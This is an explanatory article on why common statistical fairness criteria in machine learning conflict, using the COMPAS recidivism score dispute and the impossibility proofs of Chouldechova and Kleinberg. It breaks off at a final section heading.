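# Conflicts between mathematical definitions of fairness in machine learning

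## What was the dispute over the COMPAS risk score about?

Researchers in machine learning fairness study whether systems that learn from past data to make predictions about people treat different groups acceptably, and how to measure this. Courts, lenders and employers use these predictions to help decide whom to release, lend to or hire. The groups differ in a protected attribute, such as race or sex. Researchers have proposed many mathematical definitions of fair treatment, but several of the most natural ones conflict, so a system that meets one will, under ordinary conditions, fail another.

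The conflict became widely known in 2016 through an argument over COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a score that American criminal justice agencies use to estimate how likely a person is to commit further crimes. *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), a ProPublica story, called the software biased against Black people. Northpointe, the company that sold it, analyzed ProPublica's data and rejected the charge "unequivocally" in its *Response to ProPublica*. The two sides mostly agreed about the numbers but disagreed about which ones to compare.

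### How a questionnaire becomes a risk level

COMPAS uses 137 questions, which defendants answer or staff fill in from criminal records, according to Privacy International's *ProPublica analysis finds bias in COMPAS criminal justice risk scoring system*. Northpointe treated the formula that combines the answers into a raw score as a trade secret. Its *COMPAS Risk & Need Assessment System* (2012), a set of answers to questions from agencies, explains how the company converts raw scores into final ones. Northpointe ranks the raw scores of a norm group, a reference population such as men in jail or women on probation, from lowest to highest and divides the ranking into ten equal parts. A new person receives the number of the part into which their raw score falls.

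A COMPAS score is therefore a rank. An 8 means that someone scored higher than roughly 70% of the norm group, not that they have an 80% chance of committing a new crime. Northpointe's *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012) describes scores of 1 to 4 as typically low, 5 to 7 as moderate (often called "medium") and 8 to 10 as high. These boundaries depend partly on local policy, because each agency chooses its norm group and Northpointe told agencies they could move the cut-offs to suit their own tolerance of risk.

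Northpointe developed the scale for general recidivism, or reoffending, to predict any arrest, for a misdemeanor or a felony, within two years. ProPublica used nearly the same definition, leaving out traffic tickets, some violations of municipal ordinances and arrests for missing a court hearing. Below, "reoffended" means having a new arrest of this kind, which is an imperfect measure of crime.

### The Broward County counts

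For *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, ProPublica used a public records request to obtain the scores of all 18,610 people whom Broward County, Florida, assessed in 2013 and 2014. The reporters kept the 11,757 people assessed at the pretrial stage, where the county mainly used the score, and matched their names and birth dates to court records through April 1, 2016. A check of 400 cases found matching errors in 3.75%. For the central comparison, they used 7,214 people.

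ProPublica then set a threshold between 4 and 5, the cut-off above which a system flags a person, so medium and high scores both counted as "higher risk". It cited Northpointe's guidance that supervision agencies take more interest in medium and high scores than in low ones. With a threshold, every defendant has a yes-or-no prediction and a yes-or-no outcome, which can combine in four ways. A confusion matrix is a table of how many defendants fall into each combination.

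| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Low score, did not reoffend (true negatives) | 990 | 1,139 |
| Higher score, did not reoffend (false positives) | 805 | 349 |
| Low score, reoffended (false negatives) | 532 | 461 |
| Higher score, reoffended (true positives) | 1,369 | 505 |
| Total | 3,696 | 2,454 |

The base rate is the share of a group for whom the predicted outcome actually occurs. Among Black defendants, 1,901 of 3,696 (51.4%) reoffended, compared with 966 of 2,454 (39.4%) among white defendants. Much of the dispute comes from this 12-point difference.

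ProPublica grouped defendants by whether they later reoffended, then compared their COMPAS scores by race. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share flagged among people for whom the outcome does not occur. Of the 1,795 Black defendants who did not reoffend, 805 had higher scores, an FPR of 44.8%. For white defendants, it was 349 of 1,488, or 23.5%. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share *not* flagged among people for whom the outcome does occur. This rate was higher for white defendants, as 461 of 966 white reoffenders had low scores (47.7%), compared with 532 of 1,901 Black reoffenders (28.0%). When COMPAS was wrong, it had usually rated Black defendants too high and white defendants too low.

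Northpointe grouped people by score. The company dismissed ProPublica's error rates as of "no practical use" to a judge, who knows a defendant's score but not whether the defendant will reoffend. The relevant figure for a judge is the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged people for whom the outcome occurs. Of the 2,174 Black defendants with higher scores, 1,369 reoffended, a PPV of 63.0%. Of the 854 white defendants with higher scores, 505 reoffended, a PPV of 59.1%. A higher score meant about the same thing for both groups, and if anything it was slightly more predictive of reoffending for Black defendants.

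Both calculations use the same 805 people, the Black defendants who had higher scores but did not reoffend. ProPublica divided them by all Black defendants who did not reoffend and got 45%. Dividing them by all Black defendants with higher scores gives 37%, and the same calculation for white defendants gives 41%. ProPublica confused the two fractions in a follow-up article, describing the 45% as a share of Black defendants rated higher risk.

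### The case that the score was unbiased

Northpointe also argued that the unequal error rates were "a natural consequence of using unbiased scoring rules" for groups whose scores have different distributions. If one group contains more people with the characteristics that precede arrest, more of its members will score above any given threshold, including some who never reoffend.

Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, who were outside the company, also disputed ProPublica's analysis in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* (September 2016). They said they were not advocating for COMPAS but thought ProPublica had ignored the accepted test for bias, which is calibration. Here, calibration means that people with the same score reoffend at the same rate, whatever their race. Among 5,278 Black and white defendants from ProPublica's files, they found that 29% of white and 35% of Black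 defendants with low scores reoffended, compared with 53% and 56% in the medium band and 73% and 75% in the high band. Adding race to age, sex and score did not significantly improve predictions of reoffending. The score also ranked people about equally well within each group. A randomly chosen reoffender had a higher score than a randomly chosen non-reoffender about 70% of the time among Black defendants and 69% among white defendants.

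This is good evidence for approximate calibration, though the fit is looser than the summary suggests. The six-point gap in the low band is not trivial, and the gaps for violent offenses were wider in relative terms, with arrest rates in the high band of 38% for white defendants and 47% for Black defendants. In all of these comparisons, Black defendants were somewhat more likely to have a new arrest than white defendants at the same risk level, which is the opposite of what one would expect if COMPAS had simply added points for race.

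Flores and colleagues made two further objections that bear on the error rates themselves. The first was that the developers had built the recidivism scale for people under supervision after their cases were decided, but ProPublica had tested it on people awaiting trial. ProPublica answered that Broward County used the score primarily for pretrial decisions. That seems a sufficient answer for a study of how the score worked there, and the objection is perhaps better directed at the county.

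The other objection was that grouping medium scores with high ones inflates false positives, and that a fuller analysis would also try the cut-off between 7 and 8. When Flores and colleagues did so, the false positive rate fell to 14% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants, while the false negative rate rose to 62% and 80%. A disparity remained at this stricter cut-off. The gap in false positive rates shrank from about 20 percentage points to 9, but the ratio between them grew to nearly three to one.

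### ProPublica's reply

ProPublica's reporters agreed with Northpointe that more Black defendants would get higher scores if more of them reoffended, but wrote that this was "not the whole story". Equal predictive value serves the people who use the score, mainly judges. A defendant who is not going to reoffend cares about the chance of getting a higher score anyway, and in Broward County that chance was nearly twice as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. The statistician Andrew Gelman told ProPublica that a system could be unbiased from the sentencer's perspective and biased from the defendant's.

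The reply also compared the share of each group rated higher risk with the share that reoffended. COMPAS had rated 59% of Black defendants higher risk, although only 51% reoffended, and 35% of white defendants, although 39% did. ProPublica took this to mean that COMPAS overestimated risk for Black defendants and underestimated it for white defendants. That interpretation depends heavily on the threshold. At the stricter cut-off that Flores and colleagues tried, about 27% of Black defendants and 11% of white defendants count as high risk. Both figures are far below the share of each group that reoffended, so neither group's risk looks overestimated, although a relative difference between the groups remains.

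ProPublica also used a regression, a statistical model that estimates the effect of one factor while holding others fixed. It modeled the odds of a higher score using race, age, sex, prior offenses, the seriousness of the charge and whether the person later reoffended. With the other factors held equal, Black defendants had about 1.6 times the odds of a higher score, which ProPublica converted to a 45% greater likelihood of getting one. Flores and colleagues thought the model was backward, since a later arrest cannot cause an earlier score. But the model is coherent as a description. Like ProPublica's original comparison, it compares people with the same eventual outcome, but it also matches them on factors such as age and record. A score that draws on other information, such as employment and education, can show a racial gap in that comparison and still be calibrated.

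ProPublica mistakenly concluded from likelihood ratios that a white defendant with a higher score was more likely to reoffend than a Black defendant with one. In its own data, 59% of white defendants with higher scores reoffended, compared with 63% of Black defendants. The likelihood ratio, which is the share of reoffenders flagged divided by the FPR, was 2.23 for white defendants and 1.61 for Black defendants. The odds that a flagged defendant reoffends equal this ratio times the odds before the score is known, which were higher for Black defendants. The result is about 1.70 (1.06 × 1.61), or 63%, for Black defendants and about 1.45 (0.65 × 2.23), or 59%, for white defendants.

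None of this shows that either side's main figures were wrong. Researchers soon proved that no realistic score could have passed both sides' tests when the base rates were this far apart.

### An error in the data

The figures had a flaw that neither side noticed at the time. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, plotted the defendants by the date of their COMPAS assessment and found that the two-year file included people it should have excluded. Because the court records ended on April 1, 2016, nobody assessed after April 1, 2014 could have two full years of follow-up. ProPublica had dropped people assessed after that date if they had not reoffended but kept them if they had, so the file contained 998 extra reoffenders. Removing them reduces the file from 7,214 people to 6,216 and the overall two-year reoffending rate from 45.1% to 36.2%.

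| | Black, original | Black, corrected | White, original | White, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 51.4% | 42.8% | 39.4% | 30.2% |
| FPR | 44.8% | 44.8% | 23.5% | 23.5% |
| FNR | 28.0% | 27.9% | 47.7% | 48.8% |
| PPV | 63.0% | 54.6% | 59.1% | 48.6% |

The correction doesn't change the FPR, because the FPR involves only people who did not reoffend and none of them are removed. The FNR involves only reoffenders, and it barely changes because the 998 extra people had almost the same mix of low and higher scores as the reoffenders who belonged in the file. The PPV is the share of flagged people who reoffended, so removing reoffenders lowers it in both groups.

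Correcting ProPublica's data error leaves its main finding intact. Northpointe's looks a little weaker, since the gap in PPV widens from about four points to six. ProPublica's secondary claim, that COMPAS underestimated white defendants' risk, does not hold, because 32% of them had higher scores in the corrected data and 30% reoffended. The difference in base rates, which causes the conflict, stays at about 12 or 13 points. Many researchers have used the original file to test fairness methods, and most discussions of the case still quote the original counts.

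### The same argument in educational testing

Researchers studying school and employment tests had already debated many of the same questions. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) traces their debate to the years after the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. T. Anne Cleary counted a test as biased if predictions from a common formula were consistently too high or too low for one group, which is close to the standard Flores and colleagues later applied to COMPAS. Thorndike objected in 1971 that fair selection should admit each group in proportion to the share of its members who would succeed, much as ProPublica would compare the share of each group with higher scores to the share who reoffended. In the same year, Darlington restated both rules in terms of correlations and proved that they conflict unless the test predicts perfectly or the outcome is uncorrelated with group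 membership. Cole, in *Bias in Selection*, proposed instead that applicants who could succeed should have the same chance of selection whatever their group. Applied to COMPAS, this means that defendants who will not reoffend should have the same chance of a low score, so false positive rates should be equal across groups. By 1976 Petersen and Novick were examining whether both error rates were equal across groups, and whether predictive values were, the two kinds of comparison at issue in Broward County forty years later. Research on such formulas then largely stopped. Petersen and Novick thought the field should weigh the social benefits and harms of selection directly, and Cole wrote in 2001 that some thirty years of work had produced no analysis that could show unequivocally whether a test was fair.

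## How do the main group definitions of fairness differ?

ProPublica and Northpointe calculated different fractions from the same confusion matrix. Researchers have proposed dozens of such comparisons. In *Fairness Definitions Explained*, Verma and Rubin (2018) applied the most prominent ones to a single case, which was fair under some and unfair under others. *Classification*, a chapter of a textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, sorts most of these comparisons into three families.

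Let Y be the outcome (1 if a person reoffends, 0 if not), S the score and G the group. The symbol ⊥ means "is statistically independent of", and a vertical bar means "given".

- Independence, S ⊥ G: the score has the same distribution in every group.
- Separation, S ⊥ G | Y: among people with the same outcome, the score has the same distribution in every group.
- Sufficiency, Y ⊥ G | S: among people with the same score, the outcome is equally frequent in every group.

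A decision at a threshold is a score with two values, D = 1 for people the system flags and D = 0 for everyone else, so the same definitions apply with D in place of S. Each definition then reduces to one or two fractions from the confusion matrix. The table applies the seven criteria that *Maximal Combinations of Fairness Definitions* (Defrance and De Bie, 2025) lists as common for yes-or-no predictions. It uses ProPublica's original counts and threshold. TP, FP, TN and FN are the numbers of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives. The false omission rate (FOR) is the share of people not flagged for whom the outcome occurs.

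| Family | Criterion | What must be equal | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | Demographic parity | Share flagged: (TP + FP) / everyone | 58.8% | 34.8% |
| Separation | Predictive equality | FPR: FP / (FP + TN) | 44.8% | 23.5% |
| Separation | Equal opportunity | FNR: FN / (FN + TP) | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Sufficiency | Predictive parity | PPV: TP / (TP + FP) | 63.0% | 59.1% |
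| Sufficiency | FOR parity | FOR: FN / (FN + TN) | 35.0% | 28.8% |
| None | Overall accuracy equality | Accuracy: (TP + TN) / everyone | 63.8% | 67.0% |
| None | Treatment equality | False negatives per false positive: FN / FP | 0.66 | 1.32 |

COMPAS fails all seven definitions if equality has to be exact, but the gaps between groups range from 3 percentage points in accuracy to 24 in the share of people flagged.

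These criteria depend only on the outcome, the prediction and the group. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, call such criteria "oblivious". An outsider can check them without seeing the system's formula, which is how ProPublica could test one that was a trade secret. But no oblivious test can distinguish two systems that produce identical tables of outcomes, predictions and groups for quite different reasons.

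### Independence

Independence, when applied to decisions, is usually called demographic parity or statistical parity. Applicants can use it to complain that their group gets fewer of the jobs, loans or college places. They don't need to know how anyone would have performed, because the calculation leaves out the outcome, Y.

Independence is most natural to require when the decision hands out something desirable and the groups have an equal claim to it. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, considers it well suited to employment and admissions but hard to motivate for predicting recidivism. In Broward County, independence would require COMPAS to flag the same share of two groups that reoffended at rates of 51% and 39%. Even a predictor that flagged every future reoffender and nobody else would violate this requirement.

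Leaving out Y also lets some bad decisions satisfy the definition. As Hardt and colleagues point out, a lender could accept qualified applicants from one group and unqualified applicants from another, as long as the percentages match. This can happen without malice if the lender has little data on the second group. The carelessly accepted applicants will then default more often, which gives their group a worse record for the next round of lending. *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (Berk, Heidari and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a court that jails women who pose no danger so that it releases men and women at the same rate.

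*Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) defines a weaker version, conditional statistical parity, which compares only people who are alike in some respect. For example, a court would detain equal shares of Black and white defendants among those with the same number of prior convictions. The result depends heavily on which factors count as legitimate reasons to treat people differently. An employer who discriminates by demanding more education than a job needs will pass a test that compares only equally educated applicants.

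### Separation

Hardt and colleagues proposed the best-known form of separation, equalized odds. A predictor satisfies it if the prediction and the protected attribute are independent conditional on the outcome. For a yes-or-no decision and any two groups a and b, this means

P(D = 1 | Y = y, G = a) = P(D = 1 | Y = y, G = b), for both y = 0 and y = 1.

Equalized odds requires groups to have equal false positive rates (the case y = 0) and equal true positive rates (the case y = 1). Since the true positive rate is 1 minus the false negative rate, false negative rates are equal too. Average predictions may still differ between groups, but only because average outcomes differ. A perfect predictor always satisfies equalized odds.

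Equal opportunity, also from Hardt and colleagues, keeps only the equation for y = 1. In their main example, Y = 1 means repaying a loan, which is the good outcome, and D = 1 means getting a loan. People who would repay must then have the same chance of getting a loan whatever their group, but the definition does not restrict how the lender treats people who would default.

This causes confusion when Y = 1 is the bad outcome, as it is for COMPAS. Equal opportunity then literally means that future reoffenders are equally likely to be flagged across groups, which is how the table applies it. But the defendants who will *not* reoffend are the ones who correspond to reliable borrowers, and giving them an equal chance of a low score means equalizing the FPR. Berk and colleagues interpret equal opportunity this way for recidivism, whereas Corbett-Davies and colleagues call an equal FPR predictive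 equality. Defrance and De Bie show that swapping the labels "positive" and "negative" turns equal opportunity into predictive equality and predictive parity into FOR parity. Readers comparing results from different papers may therefore need to check which outcome each paper calls positive.

Separation addresses the complaint of people who are wrongly flagged, which ProPublica raised about COMPAS. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) write in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* that people who do not have the predicted outcome but belong to the higher-scoring group "have done nothing to warrant these higher scores". Separation is a natural requirement where errors harm the individual and the true outcome later becomes known, as in lending or medical diagnosis. It can also matter where the harm is milder. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a woman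 who would like to see advertisements for football and should be as likely to see them as an equally interested man.

Hardt and colleagues also argue that equalized odds gives lenders an incentive to collect better data. A lender that predicts poorly for one group cannot leave that group with more errors, so it loses money until it collects better data. This shifts the cost of poor prediction to the lender, which is able to improve the predictions. The argument assumes that better data exist and that the recorded outcome is a reasonable measure of what people deserve.

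Kleinberg and colleagues also define a version of separation for scores that uses averages. Balance for the negative class means that people without the outcome have the same average score in each group, and balance for the positive class means the same for people with it. Both conditions are weaker than separation because two groups can have the same average score but different distributions, so a threshold could still produce unequal error rates.

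### Sufficiency

For a yes-or-no decision, sufficiency requires both equal PPV and equal FOR, which Berk and colleagues together call conditional use accuracy equality. Northpointe emphasized PPV in its defense, where the gap was about four points, but the gap in FOR was about six.

Some of this could be due to chance. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, criticizes the usual practice of calculating a single number and comparing it with a fixed limit, which ignores sampling error. With only 854 white defendants flagged, the 95% confidence interval for the PPV gap runs from about 0 to 8 points, so the groups might not differ in PPV. The interval for the FOR gap is about 3 to 9 points, which is hard to attribute to chance. The PPV gap is wider in the corrected data, and chance is unlikely to explain it there.

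Sufficiency addresses a problem for decision-makers who rely on the score. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that if the same score means different things for different groups, decision-makers have a clear incentive to treat people with that score differently. COMPAS scores had this problem for women and men. ProPublica estimated that 47.5% of women rated high risk reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2% of men. A judge who knew this would have reason to discount a woman's high score. Northpointe sold a separate test for women, but Broward County did not use it.

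Sufficiency is therefore a natural requirement whenever someone, such as a judge or a doctor, must act on a score. Chouldechova notes that it is also a widely accepted standard in educational and psychological testing.

Calibration within groups is slightly stricter, because the score must also equal the probability:

P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = g) = s, for every score s and group g.

COMPAS scores are ranks, so they cannot be calibrated within groups as they stand. But if a score satisfies sufficiency, replacing each value with the reoffending rate of the people who received it produces a score that is calibrated within groups. Sufficiency and calibration within groups are therefore nearly equivalent, and many authors call both "calibration". Flores and colleagues used that name when they tested sufficiency. Corbett-Davies and colleagues warn that some authors also call sufficiency "predictive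 parity".

Models often satisfy sufficiency without special effort. A model trained only to predict well will tend to learn how often the outcome occurs among people with given characteristics, and a score that matches this frequency is calibrated in every group. *Classification* gives the example of a standard model trained to predict income from US census data, which was close to calibrated by race and by sex without any adjustment. The exception is a model that cannot infer group membership from its inputs. For most other systems, a rule requiring sufficiency would change little.

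### Scores and decisions at a threshold

Corbett-Davies and colleagues distinguish criteria for risk scores from criteria for decisions. The distinction matters less for independence and separation, because if a score satisfies either one, so do decisions made by applying the same threshold to all groups. For example, if non-reoffenders have the same distribution of scores in both groups, the same share of them will score above any given threshold.

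Sufficiency does not carry over in this way. A perfectly calibrated score can fail predictive parity, because the PPV averages over everyone above the threshold:

A group's positive predictive value (PPV) is the average of P(Y = 1 | S = s) across its flagged members, where s is each member's score and members are flagged if they score above the threshold.

Sufficiency makes P(Y = 1 | S = s) the same for both groups, but their positive predictive values (PPVs) can still differ if their flagged members are distributed differently across scores. Suppose a calibrated score has two values above the threshold, 0.5 and 0.8, and each group has 100 flagged members. In one group, 80 of them score 0.5 and 20 score 0.8, so 40 + 16 = 56 will have the outcome. In the other, 20 score 0.5 and 80 score 0.8, so 10 + 64 = 74 will. The PPV is therefore 56% in the first group and 74% in the second.

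The same thing happens with COMPAS on a smaller scale. Among the defendants ProPublica counted as higher risk, a little under half of the Black defendants and just under a third of the white defendants had scores of 8 to 10, the high band. Even if both groups had reoffended at the same rate within each band, medium and high, this difference would have produced a PPV gap of nearly three percentage points.

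The PPV gap grows as the threshold falls. At the lowest threshold the system flags everyone, so the PPV equals the base rate, which was 12 points higher for Black defendants. Better calibration could not close that gap. Chouldechova checked every threshold and found that COMPAS roughly satisfied predictive parity only when scores above 4, or above some higher number, counted as high risk. Its error rates differed between the groups across the whole range. A claim that a score has predictive parity should therefore specify the threshold.

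### Accuracy and the balance of errors

Overall accuracy equality belongs to none of the three families. COMPAS comes close to satisfying it, with 63.8% of predictions correct for Black defendants and 67.0% for white defendants. But accuracy weights false positives and false negatives equally, so it doesn't reflect the difference ProPublica objected to. False positives made up 60% of the errors for Black defendants and 43% for white defendants.

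Berk and colleagues suggest weighting errors by how serious they are, but then the weights can determine which group the score performs worse for. With equal weights, COMPAS made 36 errors per 100 Black defendants and 33 per 100 white defendants. Chouldechova cites estimates that a false negative is from 2.6 to more than 15 times as serious as a false positive. With the lowest estimate, the weighted totals are 59 per 100 Black defendants and 63 per 100 white defendants, so the score performs worse for white defendants.

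Treatment equality, which Berk and colleagues introduced, compares groups by their ratio of false negatives to false positives. COMPAS made about two false negatives for every three false positives among Black defendants, and about four for every three among white defendants. Berk and colleagues chose the word "treatment" because a designer can change this ratio by giving one kind of error more weight. If the designer does so for only one group, the model treats the groups differently.

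An unequal ratio is weak evidence of unequal treatment, however, as another of their examples shows. Imagine 1,000 women on parole, half of whom fail, and a model with an FPR and an FNR of 40%. It makes 200 false negatives and 200 false positives. Now imagine a group of men with the same number of successes but twice as many failures. With the same error rates, the model makes 400 false negatives and 200 false positives, so the ratio doubles only because more of the men fail. In general, where p is the base rate,

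FN / FP = (FNR / FPR) × p / (1 − p).

If COMPAS had had equal error rates for both groups, the higher base rate among Black defendants would have made their ratio of false negatives to false positives about 1.6 times the ratio for white defendants. Their ratio was actually half that of white defendants, so base rates alone cannot explain the difference.

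## Why can these definitions not all hold at once?

A better score than COMPAS could narrow several of the gaps between Black and white defendants, but no realistic score could close all of them while the base rates differ. The base rate, the error rates and the predictive values are all fractions of the same four counts, so fixing some of these fractions determines the others.

### An equation linking the rates

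Chouldechova expresses this dependence in one equation, which takes only a few lines to derive. Consider a group of n people with base rate p. The outcome occurs for p × n of them, and the system flags a share 1 − FNR of these people, so the number of true positives is

TP = (1 − FNR) × p × n.

The outcome does not occur for the other (1 − p) × n people. The system flags a share FPR of them, so the number of false positives is

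FP = FPR × (1 − p) × n.

The PPV provides another way to count false positives. If 60% of flagged people have the outcome, there are 40 false positives for every 60 true positives. In general,

FP = TP × (1 − PPV) / PPV.

Substituting the expressions for TP and FP into this equation and dividing both sides by (1 − p) × n gives

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR).

The derivation does not depend on how the system works, so the equation holds for any confusion matrix with at least one true positive. For Black defendants in Broward County, the three factors are about 1.06, 0.59 and 0.72, and their product is the observed FPR of 45%.

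Now suppose a developer wants predictive parity and equal false negative rates. Let the PPV be 61% and the FNR 35% in both groups, which is close to what COMPAS achieved for the two groups combined. The base rates are still 51.4% and 39.4%, so

- for Black defendants, FPR = 1.058 × 0.639 × 0.65 = 44%;
- for white defendants, FPR = 0.650 × 0.639 × 0.65 = 27%.

Changing the PPV and FNR that the two groups share would change both false positive rates but not the ratio between them. As long as there are any false positives, that ratio equals the ratio of the two groups' odds of reoffending, p / (1 − p), which is about 1.6 here. ProPublica found a larger ratio, 1.9, mainly because COMPAS also flagged a larger share of Black reoffenders (72%) than of white reoffenders (52%). At a similar PPV, flagging more reoffenders means flagging more non-reoffenders too.

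A developer can choose which equality to give up. Chouldechova works through the options with the COMPAS data:

- Keep the PPV and the FPR equal. If Black defendants had the same PPV and FPR as white defendants, their FNR would have to rise from 28% to around 70%, so the score would miss most Black reoffenders.
- Keep the PPV and the FNR equal. The false positive rates then differ, as in the calculation above.
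- Keep both error rates equal. If Black defendants had the error rates of white defendants, their PPV would be 70%, compared with 59% for white defendants.

Chouldechova suggests that giving up equal PPV may be the best option in at least some cases, because of who would be harmed by the alternatives. If a court added a year to the sentence of everyone with a higher score, and the scores had COMPAS's actual error rates, Black defendants who would not reoffend would serve about 11 weeks longer on average than white defendants who would not. Black reoffenders would serve about 10 weeks longer than white reoffenders. Equalizing only one error rate removes one of these differences but may widen the other.

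The equation allows a narrow exception. Matsui Smola and Smola showed in *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) that a system can have equal error rates and equal PPV despite different base rates if it produces no true positives or no false positives. A system with no true positives is useless, but one with no false positives can still be useful. Suppose a score flags 10% of the reoffenders in each group and nobody else. Its PPV is 100%, its FPR is zero and its FNR is 90% in both groups. It still violates sufficiency, because 49% of unflagged Black defendants and 37% of unflagged white defendants would reoffend.

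### The theorem for risk scores

Chouldechova's equation applies at one threshold. Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result for scores themselves, which covers cases where a judge sees a number instead of a yes-or-no label. They consider three conditions on scores between 0 and 1: calibration within groups, balance for the positive class and balance for the negative class. The two balance conditions require people with the same outcome to have the same average score in every group.

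Their theorem states that a score can satisfy all three conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or the available data allow perfect prediction.

The proof starts from calibration, which means that if 100 people in one group have a score of 0.3, 30 of them have the outcome. Their scores also add up to 30. The two numbers match in the same way at every other score, so the sum of everyone's scores in the group equals the number of people in it with the outcome. Dividing both by the size of the group shows that the group's average score equals its base rate, p.

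Now let y be the average score of people with the outcome and x the average score of people without it. The balance conditions make x and y the same in both groups. In a group with base rate p, a share p of people average y and a share 1 − p average x, so the group's average score is p·y + (1 − p)·x. Calibration requires this average to equal p. For groups a and b,

p_a·y + (1 − p_a)·x = p_a,

p_b·y + (1 − p_b)·x = p_b.

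Subtracting one equation from the other gives

(p_a − p_b)(y − x) = p_a − p_b.

If the base rates differ, we can divide both sides by p_a − p_b, which leaves y − x = 1. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so the only solution is x = 0 and y = 1. An average of 1 means that every person with the outcome has a score of 1, and an average of 0 means that everyone else has a score of 0. The score therefore predicts every outcome correctly. Because the score depends only on a person's data, nobody with the outcome can have the same data as somebody without it.

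The COMPAS base rates show how calibration conflicts with the two balance conditions. Calibration requires average scores of 0.514 for Black defendants and 0.394 for white defendants, a gap of 0.12. Suppose a score satisfies both balance conditions, with reoffenders averaging 0.55 and non-reoffenders averaging 0.40 in each group. The groups' averages can then differ only because their proportions of reoffenders differ, which produces a gap of 0.12 × 0.15, or 0.018. To produce the full gap of 0.12, reoffenders would have to average 1 and non-reoffenders 0.

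*Calibration by group, error rate parity, sufficiency, and separation* (2022) presents the same argument as a graph, with x on the horizontal axis and y on the vertical. For each base rate, the averages that a calibrated score can have lie on a line. Every line passes through the point x = 0, y = 1, but the slope depends on the base rate, so the lines for two groups with different base rates meet only at that point.

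### Equal base rates and perfect prediction

When the base rates are equal, a score can easily satisfy all three conditions. In an example from Kleinberg and colleagues, everyone receives the same score, equal to the shared base rate. This score is calibrated and balanced, but a judge cannot use it to identify who is more likely to reoffend.

Even when base rates are equal, a useful score may fail to meet all the conditions. Suppose half of each group will reoffend. In one group, the data are enough to predict exactly who will, so every score is 0 or 1. In the other, the data don't help with prediction at all, so everyone scores 0.5. The score is calibrated in both groups, but non-reoffenders average 0 in the first and 0.5 in the second. Equal base rates make the conditions compatible, but a useful score can meet them all only if the data are also about equally informative for both groups.

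Perfect prediction is an exception to the theorem, but a demanding one, because people with identical records must always have the same outcome. COMPAS fell far short of this, ranking a reoffender above a non-reoffender only about 70% of the time. More data might improve predictions, but the theorem applies as long as some uncertainty remains and the base rates differ.

### Why human judges face the same conflict

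These proofs use only each person's group, outcome and score or decision, so they apply whether a formula, a judge or a coin toss produced the decision. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that their theorem therefore covers human decision-makers. Miconi (2017), in *The impossibility of "fairness"*, likewise states that such results apply to every predictor, "whether algorithmic or human".

Replacing COMPAS with judges who don't use numerical risk scores would not remove the conflict. A judge who sorts defendants into "dangerous" and "not dangerous" still produces a confusion matrix for each group, and Chouldechova's equation holds for both. An auditor might struggle to fill in the matrices, since a person in jail has little opportunity to reoffend, but the equation holds even when the error rates are hard to measure.

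The theorem also holds however the system is designed. It applies whether or not the score uses race, because the data in Kleinberg and colleagues' model may include group membership, reveal it indirectly or leave it out. Assigning some scores at random does not avoid the conflict either. Their model assumes that the decision-maker knows the true probability of the outcome for every combination of recorded facts. A real developer has to estimate these probabilities from limited data, which can only make it harder to satisfy all the definitions at once.

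### Conflicts between pairs of definitions

Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem involves three conditions, but even two of independence, separation and sufficiency can conflict, whichever two are chosen. Matsui Smola and Smola prove this for outcomes with two values. In the proofs below, groups a and b have different base rates, p_a and p_b, and each includes people with and without the outcome.

#### Independence and separation

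Under separation, people with the outcome receive a given score s equally often in both groups. Call this share r₁(s), and let r₀(s) be the corresponding share among people without the outcome. The share of group a with score s is then

P(S = s | G = a) = p_a·r₁(s) + (1 − p_a)·r₀(s),

and the formula for group b is the same with p_b in place of p_a. Independence requires the two groups' shares to be equal. Subtracting one from the other gives

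(p_a − p_b)(r₁(s) − r₀(s)) = 0.

The base rates differ, so r₁(s) = r₀(s) for every score s. People with the outcome therefore receive each score at the same rate as people without it, so the score carries no information about the outcome.

*Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak, 2026) illustrates this with a hypothetical bank that uses a model to choose which mortgage applications to investigate further. Of 2,000 younger applicants, 200 (10%) would repay on time, compared with 2,000 (33%) of 6,000 more experienced workers. In one scenario, the model selects 60 of the 200 younger applicants who would repay and 540 of the 1,800 who would not. Among the experienced workers, it selects 600 of the 2,000 who would repay and 1,200 of the 4,000 who would not. The model satisfies independence and separation because it selects 30%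 of each of these four groups, but it is no better than random selection at identifying who would repay.

Miconi adds another measure to the conflict: the number of people flagged divided by the number with the outcome. This is essentially the ratio that Thorndike wanted to equalize in educational testing. When error rates are equal, the ratio is

(1 − FNR) + FPR × (1 − p) / p,

which is lower for the group with the higher base rate unless the system makes no false positives.

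#### Independence and sufficiency

Let f(s) be the share of people with score s who have the outcome. Sufficiency makes this share the same in both groups. A group's base rate is the average of f(s) over its members, so

p_a = Σ f(s) × P(S = s | G = a),

where the sum runs over all scores. The formula for p_b differs only in using group b's distribution of scores. Independence makes the two distributions identical, which would make p_a and p_b equal. They are not, so no score can satisfy both definitions.

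This conflict has no exceptions. Even a perfect predictor, which satisfies sufficiency, violates independence because it flags each group at its base rate. Giving everyone the same score satisfies independence, but it violates sufficiency because the outcome is still more common in one group than in the other.

#### Separation and sufficiency

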